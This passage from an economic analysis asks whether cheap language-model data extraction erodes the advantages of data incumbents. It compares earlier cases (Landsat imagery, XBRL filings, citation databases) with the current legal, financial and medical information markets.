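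Confidentiality limits pooling further. A law firm may refuse to let a vendor use its searches to improve a rival firm's results, because the searches could reveal a client's strategy. Hagiu notes that AI companies already offer businesses models that keep their data separate. If most customers insist on this, each customer's data can improve the product only for that customer. An established vendor would then have a strong hold on its current customers but little extra to offer new ones, so an entrant could compete on nearly equal terms for firms that have not yet chosen a vendor.

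Entrants can sometimes find substitutes for customer data. Hagiu argues that buying data is usually easier than winning users, and that unique customer data is rare. Vaak, a Japanese start-up, used 100,000 hours of shop video to train software to spot shoplifters, and other start-ups could get similar video fairly easily. Substitutes may be harder to find in specialised fields. A competitor cannot buy a lender's default records if the lender refuses to sell, and it can learn little about loans to small hospitals from public records of home loans.

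A large archive can also be of the wrong kind. The founder of x.ai, a start-up that made an assistant for arranging meetings and is unrelated to Elon Musk's xAI, said that Google had no useful data at all for the task, despite its vast numbers of emails and calendar entries. None of those records showed how people reply when a machine negotiates with them. Data vendors may be in a similar position as their customers begin to use AI agents. Compustat's decades of accounts don't show how analysts correct an agent's work, so S&P will have to collect those corrections from now on, as will its challengers and the developers of the general models that many agents use.

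## What happened when structured data became cheap before

Specialised data has become much cheaper several times before, and researchers have studied the effects on large and small firms. From the 1970s, NASA's Landsat satellites gave gold explorers cheap images of the ground. From 2009, the SEC made companies publish machine-readable accounts. More recently, free and cheaper databases of research papers have competed with two expensive ones. For gold and company accounts, researchers could compare places or companies affected by the change with others that were not. For research databases, the evidence is mainly what universities have done with their subscriptions.

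### Satellite images and gold

The first Landsat satellite went into orbit in 1972. A US government data centre sold the images to buyers in any country, at about $10 for a 10-inch negative and $50 for a 40-inch colour print, and claimed no intellectual property in them. Geologists used them to find faults, large breaks in the Earth's crust where minerals often occur. Big mining companies already had aerial photographs and field surveys, while small ones relied mostly on public information and their founders' knowledge.

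Nagaraj (2015), in *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, divided the world's land into 9,493 blocks, each about 185 kilometres across, and matched them with 740 significant gold discoveries between 1950 and 1990. Blocks received usable satellite images at different times, for reasons that had little to do with gold. The satellites' tape recorders wore out early, and clouds hid some regions for years. NASA also kept its mission planners away from mining companies to avoid favouring any of them. Nagaraj compared the change in discoveries after a block received a clear image with the change in blocks that did not yet have one. This removes the effects of lasting differences between blocks and of worldwide changes such as a rise in the gold price.

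On average, a block had a 0.19 per cent chance of a discovery in a given year. A clear image raised that chance by about 0.16 percentage points, nearly doubling it. The increase appeared about seven years after the image, which is roughly how long exploration takes. A second method, using only differences in cloudiness, gave a much larger effect. Nagaraj accepts that its assumptions may not hold, so the smaller figure is safer.

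The industry calls small exploration firms funded by investors "juniors", and companies with income from working mines "seniors". Seniors made about three-quarters of the extra discoveries. But juniors had found very little gold before, so their extra discoveries were 5.8 times their earlier rate, compared with 1.7 times for seniors. In the 2022 journal version, *The Private Impact of Public Data*, Nagaraj puts the juniors' share of discoveries at about 10 per cent before the images and 25 per cent after.

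An example with invented numbers shows why cheap images can help small firms (juniors) more than large ones (seniors). Suppose one site in ten holds gold worth $100 million. A senior with its own surveys can explore a site for $6 million, while a junior needs $20 million. Without images, a site is worth $10 million on average, so seniors explore and juniors stay away. Then images show promising faults on a fifth of the sites, and 30 per cent of those hold gold, against 5 per cent of the rest. A promising site is worth $30 million on average, enough to attract juniors too. Seniors also gain, because they can skip the other sites, which are worth only $5 million on average.

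Juniors did not gain everywhere. Nagaraj grouped regions into thirds by mining executives' ratings of local laws, taxes and property rights. In the best third, the extra discoveries were 15 times the earlier rate for juniors and 6.6 times for seniors. In the worst third, seniors gained a little and juniors found less than before, perhaps because they had moved to better-run regions. The ratings come from a 2014 survey, long after the discoveries, so they are only a rough guide to earlier conditions. Still, a junior with a good satellite image needed a secure legal claim to the land, much as a start-up with a good model needs permission to use a hospital's notes.

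The juniors used the images but did not sell them. Landsat also had no established seller of satellite images to displace, and the French company Spot Image was able to start a commercial service in the 1980s. The gold study is therefore better evidence about firms that build on cheap data, such as small investment funds, than about rivals to Compustat.

### Company accounts that a program can read

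The SEC phased in its XBRL tagging rule. The largest companies, with at least $5 billion of shares in public hands, had to tag their accounts for financial years ending from June 2009. Companies above $700 million followed a year later, and the rest a year after that. Researchers could therefore compare companies that had started tagging with similar ones that had not.

Blankespoor, Miller and White (2014) studied bid-ask spreads, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for a share, in the first year of tagging. Dealers widen the spread when they fear that some customers know more than they do. Around 10-K filings, spreads widened for companies that had begun tagging, compared with matched companies that had not. Trading volume fell, especially in small trades. The likely explanation is that better-equipped investors could use the tags and others could not, so the others traded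 less. The effect seemed to weaken somewhat in later years.

Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim (2018), in *Leveling the playing field between large and small institutions*, compared large and small institutional investors using a database of 47 million orders from 982 institutions. They counted the top 25% by yearly trading volume as large. Once a company began tagging, small institutions increased their trading around its 10-K more than large ones did. Small institutions also reacted faster and traded shares that they had previously not traded at that time of year. Their choice of shares improved more too, measured by price changes up to three days after the filing.

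The researchers then repeated the tests on earnings announcements, which come out before the tagged report. The gap between small and large institutions did not change around those announcements, so a general improvement in small funds is an unlikely explanation. Institutions that rarely traded a company's shares showed no effect either. However, the main sample stops in 2010, and only 13 of its 949 companies had tagged their accounts in 2009, so the result depends mostly on one year. It held when the researchers added 2011 and 2012, but for those years they had to guess an institution's size from the size of its broker.

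Both findings can be right because the studies compare different groups. A tagged filing was useful only to someone with software to read it and enough accounting knowledge to notice mistakes. According to research that Bhattacharya and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the early filings contained errors, averaging seven each, and 40 per cent of the tags that companies invented duplicated standard ones. Most individual investors could not deal with these errors. The largest institutions needed the tags less because some had built their own systems, such as Morgan Stanley's ModelWare, which already turned company accounts into a form that a program could read. Small funds had the skills but no such system, so they had the most to gain.

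The gains of small funds could explain part of the wider spreads, because dealers who used to worry about a few well-informed large investors now had to worry about many well-informed small funds as well. Measuring individual investors by the size of their trades, as the 2014 study did, is also a problem because institutions had begun to split large orders into small ones.

Tools and habits also changed. In a Columbia University survey of 26 analysts and investors from the early years, only 8 per cent, about two people, used the tagged data. In 2018 the SEC adopted Inline XBRL, which puts the tags inside the document that people read. The American Accounting Association's *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the iXBRL Adoption* summarises a study in which share prices absorbed the information in reports faster after that change. SEC staff conclude in the *Semi-Annual Report to Congress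 Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026) that tagging has reduced the advantages of insiders and local investors. They cite the 2018 study in support and the 2014 study as contrary evidence.

### What happened to the sellers of company data

Penn State Smeal's *New format leads to enhanced interpretability and consistency of financial data* reports that most analysts still buy from commercial vendors, even though the tagged figures are free to download. The tagged figures are also more detailed and available as soon as a company files, while vendors can take days or weeks. One might have expected the free data to hurt vendors like S&P, and accounting researchers thought that EDGAR Online, a smaller competitor to Compustat, could flourish under the rule.

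The Penn State researchers compared the two sources across 20,410 annual reports from 2012 to 2019 and found discrepancies in more than 90 per cent of the vendors' data items. Some differences are deliberate, as when Compustat moves a pension charge like UPS's to another column. The researchers object that vendors do not describe these adjustments, which makes them hard to tell from mistakes. The conclusions of some academic studies depended on which source they used.

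Kai Du, one of the researchers, blames "inertia", since switching takes a lot of effort for someone who has worked with a vendor's data for 20 years. The tagged figures also start only in 2009, so they are a poor replacement for anyone who needs decades of history.

Market-wide figures are consistent with vendors having been largely unharmed. A-Team Insight's *Thomson Reuters and Bloomberg Remain at the Top for Data Provision* put worldwide spending on financial data and analysis at $23 billion in 2008, with 58 per cent going to Thomson Reuters and Bloomberg. *Lesson 47*, a set of lecture slides by Osterrieder (2025), put it at about $45 billion in 2024, with 55 per cent going to Bloomberg and LSEG, which had bought Thomson Reuters' former financial data business. The two estimates may not count the same products, and much of the money pays for live prices, which the tags did not affect.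 The figures also cannot show how much more vendors would have earned without the rule.

Some newcomers did build on the tags, mostly by selling analysis. Calcbench, which sells tools for searching tagged filings, used lease notes from more than 1,500 companies to estimate the debts that a new accounting rule would soon bring onto their balance sheets. According to the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, Calcbench found $586 billion of such debt. More than 25 companies had liabilities at least twice as large as the ones they reported. Doing this by hand would have required reading every note.

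### Databases of research papers

Web of Science, owned by Clarivate, and Scopus, owned by Elsevier, record research papers and the citations between them. Researchers use them to find papers, and universities use them to count publications and citations. The early citation index was affordable only because a small share of the literature receives most citations. Eugene Garfield, who created the index, realised this, so his staff did not have to process everything.

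Much of the basic work has since become cheaper. Publishers now deposit titles, authors and references with Crossref, a non-profit organisation that registers permanent identifiers for papers. Digital Science's Dimensions, which has free and paid versions, and the free index OpenAlex showed that much of the older databases' content could be produced at lower cost. Hook sees this as a sign that barriers to entry and the difficulty of switching had kept the older databases' prices higher than the work required. He ran the company that sells Dimensions, but the buyers' behaviour gives his view some support.

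Sorbonne University ended its Web of Science subscription at the end of 2023. SPARC, which campaigns for open research, reports that the university found a different substitute for each use:

- For finding papers, researchers turned to other library services or Google Scholar.
- For systematic reviews, which try to cover every study on a question, the university recommended Matilda, a tool with French public funding.
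- For tracking its own publications, the university switched to OpenAlex.

France's national research organisation, the CNRS, dropped Scopus in 2024 but kept Web of Science for a time because its researchers used it much more. It dropped Web of Science too from January 2026, partly to save €1.4 million a year and partly because it objects to judging researchers by citation counts. In Finland, the University of Jyväskylä's *The subscription to the Web of Science database will end* (2025) gives rising costs as the reason and recommends Scopus and Dimensions as alternatives, so one established seller may have gained from another's loss.

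These announcements come from institutions that wanted to explain a cancellation. Universities that renew have nothing to announce, so the announcements show that cancelling is possible but not how common it is.

The older databases have kept customers partly because so many institutions use them. CNRS deputy chief executive Alain Schuhl says that institutions stayed with Web of Science because it let them compare themselves with most of the world's universities, a comparison they lose for a while if they leave. Public employees had also spent years correcting the records of who worked where, and Schuhl complains that they "worked for free to lock ourselves collectively into a paid system". OpenAlex still needs a lot of the same curation. Maastricht University has chosen to pay for a partner subscription to OpenAlex, which is free to use, so that it can influence which material the index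 adds.

University rankings are another source of demand. Hardiman Library's *Beyond Closed Research Metrics* (2026) explains that Scopus data supply 30 per cent of a university's score in the Times Higher Education ranking and 20 per cent in the QS ranking. US News uses Web of Science. A university that cancels Scopus still appears in these rankings, but it can no longer easily check the figures behind its position. Rankings can change supplier, however. In July 2023, CWTS, the Dutch research centre that publishes the Leiden Ranking, announced an open edition of the ranking. Sorbonne University lists this among the developments that helped it leave Web of Science.

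The older databases' revenue is harder to establish because Clarivate and RELX, Elsevier's parent company, report revenue for broad divisions, without separate figures for Web of Science or Scopus. The CNRS saving shows what one very large customer paid.

### When cheap data brought new competitors

The outcome depended more on how people used the data than on which field they worked in.

| Use | Cheap source | Cost of an error | Result |
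|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look for gold | Landsat images | A wasted survey or drill hole | Small firms entered |
| Trading on this year's 10-K | Tagged filings | A poor trade | Small funds caught up |
| Studying decades of company accounts | Tagged filings, from 2009 only | A misleading conclusion | Most analysts stayed with vendors |
| Finding research papers | Google Scholar, OpenAlex | A missed paper | Some universities cancelled |
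| Comparing universities | OpenAlex | A disputed ranking | Most big rankings kept the older databases |

New competitors did well where anyone could get the source, as with the images and the filings. It also helped if buyers could tolerate mistakes. Landsat images were coarse and NASA had designed them for agriculture, but an explorer would drill before building a mine, so a bad reading did limited damage. A researcher who finds nine useful papers in OpenAlex may not mind missing the tenth.

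Cheap data eroded incumbents' advantage much less where buyers needed a long history or the same figures as everyone else. A newcomer can be more accurate than Compustat and still lose a customer who wants results that match earlier work. Being the shared source is therefore an advantage separate from quality, and cheaper production does not remove it.

None of these uses put the supplier at much risk of a large lawsuit. A fund that trades on a wrong tag bears its own loss, and nobody is hurt if an index misses a paper. The cases fit the view that entry is easier where liability is low, but they include no high-liability market for comparison. They are a poor guide to medical records, where a wrong entry could affect a patient's treatment.

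### How language models differ

NASA, the SEC and Crossref each made one kind of data cheaper, which required a public programme, a legal rule and an agreement among publishers, respectively. Extracting data with language models requires no such cooperation. The models can read court judgments, building permits and the footnotes that companies tagged badly, so several markets can change at the same time. They are also easier to use. Small investors once needed special software to read XBRL, but the SEC's staff now describe connectors that let people query the tagged data in ordinary language.

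Tagging and extraction are also paid for by different people. Companies pay to tag their own reports, and everyone gets the same data, whereas each user of a language model pays for their own extraction. In a 2018 survey of smaller US companies, those that hired an outside firm for all of the tagging paid a median of $2,500 a year. Extracting data from a 124-page annual report costs about $10 with the most accurate system that Zhang and colleagues tested. Twenty firms doing this separately would spend only about $200 in total, but they would get 20 different tables, none with the company's own statement of what each figure means. Common tags are still useful to models. The SEC cites a study in which mistakes of scale, such as reading thousands as millions, almost disappeared when the model received XBRL.

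The effect on vendors may take years to become visible. Gold discoveries rose about seven years after the images arrived, and the CNRS left Web of Science eight years after Dimensions launched. Steady sales at data vendors today are therefore weak evidence that language models will not hurt them.

Language models differ from these earlier cases most in what they do for incumbents. Large mining companies and banks gained less from cheap public data because they had already paid for something similar. Landsat did not help mining companies use the reports in their own files, which held decades of drilling results that were often trade secrets. A language model can turn those reports into a searchable record of every hole the company has drilled, including the ones that found nothing. A small exploration company can use the same model on the national geological survey's public reports, but it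 has no way to learn where the larger company has already searched without success.

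## What the legal, financial and medical information markets show

Law, finance and medicine differ in who can get the source documents. Courts publish most judgments, so legal publishers mainly sell what their editors add. Financial data firms combine free company filings with prices, ratings and other material that rivals cannot get from a public source. Hospitals keep patient records confidential, and medical publishers charge for access to many journals. If cheap extraction erodes a data advantage wherever the documents are public, legal publishers should have lost the most and holders of patient records the least.

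### Law: free judgments and the editors' layer

Westlaw and LexisNexis sell judgments together with summaries, topic classifications and a citator, a tool that shows how later courts have treated each judgment. LexisNexis owns Shepard's, which began in print in 1873, and Westlaw has KeyCite. A lawyer relying on a 1985 judgment can check whether a later court overruled, criticised or followed it. Without that check, the lawyer might cite law that no longer applies.

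A language model can do much of the work behind a citator by finding each citation in a judgment, reading the surrounding passage and classifying what the court did with the earlier case. At Scout's price, extracting 13 fields from each of the 6.7 million cases that Harvard put online would cost about $410,000. But Harvard's scans stop around 2020, so a citator built on them alone would list a judgment overruled last month as good law. Courts also sometimes reject a rule without naming every case that applied it. A model that recognised 98 per cent of the passages that overrule earlier judgments would still show 200 of every 10,000 overruled judgments as good law.

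The established citators are not very accurate either. In a 2018 article in *Law Library Journal*, Paul Hellyer compared Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite on 357 cases of negative treatment that at least one of them had flagged. All three agreed on only 53. Hellyer judged that Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third. An entrant could therefore plausibly match their accuracy, but it would find it harder to match their reputation, since a lawyer who checked Shepard's can tell a client or a judge that careful lawyers do the same.

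So far, the best-known entrants have bought access to legal publishers' content. Harvey formed an alliance with LexisNexis in June 2025. According to *Defensible Moats for Vertical AI Application Companies in a New Competitive Landscape*, the alliance gives Harvey's users answers based on US judgments and statutes, with citations checked by Shepard's. The companies also jointly developed tools for two common court filings, motions to dismiss a case and motions to decide it without a trial. Legora, a Swedish competitor, uses US legal content from Wolters Kluwer and Spanish, Portuguese and Latin American law from the publisher Tirant lo Blanch.

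Harvey and Legora could each have afforded to run a model over every free judgment instead of making these deals. Investors valued Harvey at $11 billion in March 2026 and Legora at about $5.6 billion in April. Buying was faster, and it came with a name that law firms already trusted. LexisNexis gained too, because it earns fees from Harvey's customers, and its parent company's venture fund had invested in Harvey a few months before the alliance.

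In June 2025 Clio, a Canadian company that sells software for running law firms, agreed to pay $1 billion in cash and shares for the legal database company vLex. It completed the purchase that November. vLex began in Barcelona in 2000 and merged in 2023 with Fastcase, a US service that had been collecting judgments since 1999. The combined library held more than a billion documents from over 100 countries, so Clio paid about a dollar for each. Extracting 13 fields from a billion documents at Scout's price would cost about $61 million, or 6 per cent of what Clio paid. The comparison is rough because the price also covered vLex's AI assistant, staff and customers. But it suggests that Clio was paying mostly for things other than extraction, such as years of arrangements with courts and publishers in countries where judgments are hard to collect in bulk.

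Casetext, a start-up founded in San Francisco in 2013, rebuilt a good part of the database before extraction became cheap. It offered US judgments online, built its own citator and later added CoCounsel, an assistant that ran on GPT-4. Thomson Reuters bought the company in 2023 for $650 million and now sells its own AI products under the CoCounsel name. Casetext shows that an entrant could assemble the documents and the editorial tools, but also that an incumbent may buy a successful challenger, in which case lower entry costs do not leave more competitors in the market.

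Entrants that license their data also depend on the licensor. Alexi, a legal AI start-up in Toronto, had licensed judgments from Fastcase since 2021. In November 2025, soon after Clio completed its purchase, Fastcase sued Alexi for allegedly using the data to build a competing research product. Alexi denies breaking the agreement. Alexi now gets its data from a company whose owner competes with it, and Harvey has been in a similar position with LexisNexis from the start. Free collections help even entrants that never switch to them, because they limit what publishers can charge for plain judgments.

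The two largest AI start-ups are also moving into legal products. In May 2026 Anthropic released Claude for Legal, which connects Claude to more than 20 other services, including Westlaw, CoCounsel and Harvey. OpenAI announced in June that it was building a legal product. Some customers are doing more themselves. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis announced in May that it would build its own system using its client files and past work, which no publisher has.

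The legal market fits the third position best. Plain judgments have become cheap, and the advantage has moved to the citator, the up-to-date collection and the software lawyers work in. Established publishers hold the citators and the collections, and compete with start-ups on software. The first position would look stronger if a large law firm cancelled Westlaw and LexisNexis and relied on a citator that a start-up had extracted from public judgments, or if Harvey replaced Shepard's with its own citator. If such changes were widespread, they would show in the publishers' revenue, which is still growing.

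### Finance: the fall in February 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work, that automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. During trading on Tuesday 3 February, shares fell by nearly 18 per cent at Thomson Reuters, 14 per cent at RELX, about 13 per cent at Wolters Kluwer and 9 per cent at FactSet, according to *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks*, a news report republished by LexisNexis. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was down 1.4 per cent. Thomson Reuters was heading for its largest daily loss on record, and RELX for its largest since 1988.

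Investors gave two main reasons for the falls. Analysts at Morgan Stanley reported that most of their clients expected specialised AI tools to slow the growth of Thomson Reuters' legal business. Jonathan McMullan of the investment firm Schroders said that customers who need fewer staff will pay for fewer user accounts. Neither concern is mainly about rebuilding a dataset. The legal plug-in contained instructions for tasks such as reviewing contracts, not a library of case law. Shares in advertising companies, which do not sell vertical datasets, also fell, with Omnicom losing nearly 10 per cent. The falls are therefore evidence that investors feared AI would change professional work, but only weak evidence that extraction had made the data less valuable.

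A large fall in a share price can also come from a small change in expectations. A standard formula values a share at:

P = D/(r − g)

Here D is the cash shareholders will receive next year, r is the yearly return they require, and g is the rate at which they expect the cash to grow forever. If r is 8 per cent and g is 5 per cent, the share is worth 33.3 times D. If investors cut g to 4.35 per cent, its value falls 18 per cent, to 27.4 times D. Such a slowdown would be hard to see in a company's accounts for years, so a few good quarters cannot prove the investors wrong.

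FactSet's shares have recovered part of their loss. FactSet's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed with the SEC in July, shows that the company bought back shares at an average of $219.21 between March and May. Around 3 October the price was $266, according to InTickers' *FactSet Research Systems Inc. (FDS) Stock Analysis*. That is 21 per cent higher, but it values the company at roughly $9.6 billion, less than half its $20 billion value before the decline.

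### What the data vendors have sold since

Revenue, renewals and prices show more directly whether customers are leaving. All four large vendors in the table below were still growing in late 2026. The figures come from *FactSet Research Systems Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* (Hupp, 2026), *S&P Global Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wilder, 2026), LSEG's *Q3 2026 Trading Update* (2026) and Thomson Reuters' third-quarter results (2026). Each company measures profit margin differently, so only the changes in margin are worth comparing.

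| Company | Business closest to a vertical dataset | Growth | Profit margin of the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactSet | Subscriptions | 7%, year to August 2026 | 34.5%, down 1.8 points |
| S&P Global | Market Intelligence | 5.5% to 7%, forecast for 2026 | 53.5%, up 0.6 points |
| LSEG | Data & Analytics | 5.2%, July to September 2026 | Forecast to rise by 1 to 1.2 points in 2026 |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal Professionals | 9%, July to September 2026 | 35.5%, down 0.3 points |

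After the share price fall, FactSet still expected to add between $130 million and $160 million in yearly subscriptions in its financial year, and it added $168 million. Its user count rose from 241,352 at the end of February to more than 247,000 by the July report. The fear that banks would close accounts as AI agents took over analysts' work had not come true by then.

However, contracts can delay the effect of lower prices on revenue. If a vendor's contracts last three years, a third of them come up for renewal each year, and every renewing customer wins a 10 per cent discount, revenue would fall by only about 3.3 per cent in the first year. A vendor that would otherwise have grown by 10 per cent would still report growth of nearly 7 per cent. FactSet's managers say they have "broadly" kept their prices, but that statement contains no figure outsiders can check.

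FactSet's average contract also became about 30 per cent longer in the last quarter of its financial year, and most of the value it renewed that quarter was in company-wide agreements or contracts of at least three years. Company-wide agreements partly protect FactSet when customers cut staff, because the price no longer depends directly on the number of users. Longer contracts could mean that customers expect to need FactSet for years, or that FactSet gave up some flexibility on price to keep them from leaving while AI products improve. Its reported retention rate of above 95 per cent may not show which explanation is right, because a customer that stays but pays less can still count as retained.

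FactSet also shows some signs of pressure. Its costs rose faster than its revenue, which its managers attribute to pay, technology and security. dpa-AFX's *FactSet Reaffirms FY27 Outlook* (2026) reports that the company expects subscriptions to grow 5 to 6.5 per cent in the next financial year, slower than the 7 per cent it has just achieved. This forecast is a weak signal, because companies often forecast cautiously and FactSet has just beaten an earlier forecast of its own.

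In October S&P Global announced a review of Capital IQ, its company research platform and database, and related data businesses. BFM Bourse's *S&P Global relève ses objectifs et pourrait se séparer de Capital IQ* reported that a separation was possible. Chief executive Martina Cheung told analysts that the company wanted to invest "where we are strongest", meaning credit, shares and commodities. In those markets S&P Global owns credit ratings, stock indices and benchmark energy prices, which rivals cannot extract from public documents. Capital IQ depends more on company accounts and competes with FactSet and Bloomberg.

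A separation would partly reverse the strategy of bundling data products that Bustamante saw behind S&P's purchase of IHS Markit. It would show which of its data S&P Global expects to be worth most. It would not prove that AI has damaged Capital IQ, because the division Capital IQ belongs to is still growing and companies sell weaker businesses for many reasons.

LSEG similarly plans to pay $3.535 billion for Octus, which supplies information about private loans and other debt that rarely changes hands. Private loan terms do not appear in public filings, so a model cannot extract them without access to the loan documents. The purchase matches Sutton's prediction that established firms respond to lower entry costs by spending more on quality. It would also give LSEG documents that cheap extraction makes more useful.

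Thomson Reuters also earns money from AI developers. Revenue at Reuters, its news agency, rose by 12 per cent in the third quarter, which trend.at's *Thomson Reuters Umsatz steigt um 10 Prozent* (2026) attributes to fees for using news to train AI. The increase was $25 million, compared with $67 million for the legal business. Thomson Reuters' growth figures exclude its print business, in which it sold a 51 per cent stake on 1 October.

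### Connectors for AI agents

A connector lets an AI agent query a vendor's database on a customer's behalf. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. The vendor runs a server that gives the agent a list of tools, each with a description and its inputs. One tool might take a company, an item and a year and return a figure. When an analyst asks how UPS's operating profit changed in 2007, the agent chooses that tool and fills in the inputs. The server checks that the analyst's employer has a subscription and sends back the figures, which the agent uses in its answer.

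The vendor keeps the database and can count requests, charge for them or cut off a customer that downloads too much. But it loses some control over how people use its product. Analysts who spent ten years learning FactSet's screens and formulas had a reason to stay with FactSet, but they do not need those skills to get the data by typing questions to Claude or ChatGPT.

In a hypothetical example, a bank gets $1 million of value a year from one vendor's company figures and $950,000 from a rival's. Moving its analysts to the rival's screens would cost the equivalent of $200,000 a year in training and lost time, so the first vendor can charge up to $250,000 more than the rival. If the analysts use both databases only through an AI agent, switching costs almost nothing, and the maximum premium falls to about $50,000. The vendor's premium for data that no rival has would not change, because the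 bank cannot get that data elsewhere. Connectors should therefore reduce the price of structured public data more than the price of exclusive data.

The change would be smaller in practice. Banks have old files that use a vendor's company identifiers, and people who check an agent's work want the figures to match earlier reports. Some customers also connect an agent to several databases so that it can compare two vendors' figures for the same company and flag the differences. That makes each vendor easier to replace, but it gives customers a reason to pay for more than one.

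Large customers have adopted connectors quickly. LSEG reports that more than two-thirds of its 50 largest customers have an MCP connection. More than 650 FactSet clients had a contract or trial by the end of August, although the company does not say how many were paying. FactSet's data interfaces received seven times as many calls in the last quarter as in the one before, while its subscriptions grew by about 3.5 per cent. Either existing subscriptions covered most of those calls, or each call earned FactSet very little.

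FactSet says clients that use its AI products increased their spending twice as fast as other clients in the last quarter. This does not show that the products caused the faster growth, because clients that are already expanding are more likely to try something new. AI products made up a little over 10 per cent of the subscriptions that FactSet added that quarter, or around $9 million. That is about a third of 1 per cent of its total subscriptions. LSEG expects most of the revenue from its AI products to come in later years.

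Connectors also change who collects usage data. When analysts worked on its screens, FactSet could see which tables they opened, what they compared and where they gave up. Through a connector it sees only requests for figures, while the AI company's system handles the question, the draft and the analyst's corrections. Contracts with business customers usually stop the AI company from training on that material, but the vendor does not get it either. The vendor learns less from its customers, so its lead from what Hagiu and Wright call data-enabled learning should grow more slowly.

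AI companies' bargaining power over data vendors depends on how many assistants are widely used. If most analysts worked in a single assistant, its developer could favour one vendor over another or ask vendors for a share of their fees, as Apple does with purchases in its App Store. Vendors reduce this risk by connecting to several assistants. FactSet, for example, has its own MCP server and agreements with Google Cloud and smaller AI firms. AI companies also need the vendors, because a wrong figure for a company's debt could lose them a bank as a customer.

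Connectors help entrants because they no longer need to persuade a bank to install a new workstation. When Anthropic launched its product for financial firms in July 2025, its data sources included FactSet, S&P Global and Daloopa, a start-up that uses AI to extract figures from companies' filings and presentations. Bustamante thought this kind of extraction would undermine the incumbents, and an agent can call Daloopa's data as easily as theirs. If banks begin to replace FactSet's company figures with Daloopa's, rather than use both, that will be strong evidence that cheap extraction erodes proprietary data advantages.

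### BloombergGPT and the value of private training data

In March 2023 Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters that it had trained partly on financial text. Training took about 1.3 million hours of computing on specialised chips. The company argued that training a model on both financial and general text would make it better at financial tasks without making it worse at others. In Bloomberg's tests, BloombergGPT beat general models of a similar size on most financial tasks.

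BloombergGPT soon lost its lead. In October 2023 researchers at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan published a comparison of it with OpenAI's models. One test consisted of a series of questions about the figures in company reports, some of which required several steps of arithmetic. BloombergGPT answered 43 per cent correctly, while GPT-4 answered 76 per cent correctly without being shown worked examples. GPT-4 was also better at judging whether financial news was positive or negative. BloombergGPT remained competitive at finding the names of people and organisations in financial documents, a narrower task that older software already did fairly well.

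BloombergGPT was a poor test of what private data are worth to a model's developer, although people often cite this result as proof that they are worth little. Of the roughly 709 billion tokens in its training collection, about 345 billion came from general public datasets and 298 billion from financial websites. News from other sources, company filings and press releases made up most of the rest. Bloomberg's own writing came to about 5 billion tokens, or 0.7 per cent. The model was therefore trained mostly on text that competitors could also collect, and GPT-4's advantage probably came from its greater size and better training. The comparison does show that a company with a large archive cannot expect to keep up with general models by training its own from scratch.

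Connectors give data owners an alternative, in which a general model can do the reading while they supply facts such as live prices. Thomson Reuters has built its own language model, Thomson LLM, but in November 2026 the company was still discussing commercial uses with customers.

In the financial market, the evidence for entrenchment is strongest where data are exclusive. Vendors are investing in ratings, indices, and data on private loans and prices, and customers are paying more for them. It is not yet clear what will happen to structured public data. Revenue has held up so far, which is evidence against rapid erosion, but FactSet's longer contracts and S&P's possible exit from Capital IQ are also what one would expect from firms preparing for lower prices. A fall in FactSet's revenue from renewed contracts, after customers have had time to test alternatives, would be evidence of erosion,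 while several more years of growth at stable prices would be evidence against it.

### Medicine: journals and a new reference service

Doctors have long used reference services to find out what researchers have learned about a treatment. Wolters Kluwer pays thousands of doctors to write and revise articles on clinical topics for its service, UpToDate, and hospitals pay for subscriptions. UpToDate resembles the editors' layer in Westlaw, since anyone who pays for the journals can read most of the studies behind an article.

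The start-up OpenEvidence uses language models to answer doctors' questions with citations to the research. Verified US doctors use it for free, and advertising pays for it. Anyone can read most papers' abstracts in PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, but an abstract often leaves out details such as which patients a trial excluded or how often side effects occurred. OpenEvidence needs the full text for those details, and it signed agreements with the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2025 and with the *JAMA* journals in June.

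These licences are partly why Andrusko and Rampell call OpenEvidence a walled garden. However, when the company announced the first agreement, it already claimed that about a quarter of US doctors used its product. Most of its early growth therefore came from offering a free and useful product. The licences may matter more for keeping doctors than for winning them, because rivals can copy a search tool more easily than they can get similar licences.

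The advantage also depends on which companies the publishers license their articles to. The medical societies that publish the two journals do not sell a direct equivalent of UpToDate, so OpenEvidence threatens them less than it does Wolters Kluwer. They can license the same articles to other companies unless their contracts forbid it, and each new licence would make the earlier ones less valuable. Publishers with their own reference products have less reason to help OpenEvidence. Elsevier, which publishes *The Lancet*, sells an AI service for doctors called ClinicalKey AI, and Wolters Kluwer has added AI answers to UpToDate.

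OpenEvidence gives the first position some support, because a newcomer with a language model is competing with articles that thousands of doctors spent decades writing. Investors valued it at $12 billion in January 2026, twice its value three months earlier. The sharp fall in Wolters Kluwer's share price in February shows that investors also thought an established publisher was vulnerable, although most of the worry that day was about law. But OpenEvidence had to license the most important documents, so their owners share in the gain. If OpenEvidence kept its users after losing its main journal licences, that would suggest the documents matter less than the product. A move by doctors to UpToDate's AI version would instead favour the incumbents, which already have hospital contracts and articles that doctors have checked.

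### Medicine: patient records

Flatiron gets patient records through OncoEMR, the record-keeping software it sells to many US cancer clinics. The clinics let it use the records for research once details that identify patients are removed. Flatiron acquired the software in 2014 by buying Altos Solutions. Flatiron's staff read doctors' notes and filled in facts that no standard field contained, such as when a cancer spread. Drug companies pay for the resulting datasets because they show how patients fare outside clinical trials. In 2018 the drug company Roche paid $1.9 billion for the shares in Flatiron that it did not already own.

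Language models let Flatiron extract more data from the patient notes it could already access. If a trained person needs two hours to read one patient's record, reading the records of all 374,000 patients in its prostate cancer dataset would take 748,000 hours, or about 374 years of one person's work. Flatiron had held many of the notes for years, but could not have justified the cost of that work for one disease. A new entrant using the same model, with accuracy close to that of Flatiron's expert readers, would still have no notes to run it on.

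Tempus sells genetic tests to cancer doctors and collects patients' clinical records along with the test orders, so each test it sells also adds to its data. Newcomers could in principle do the same, but they would need a laboratory, a sales force and doctors who choose their tests, and cheap extraction does not reduce those costs.

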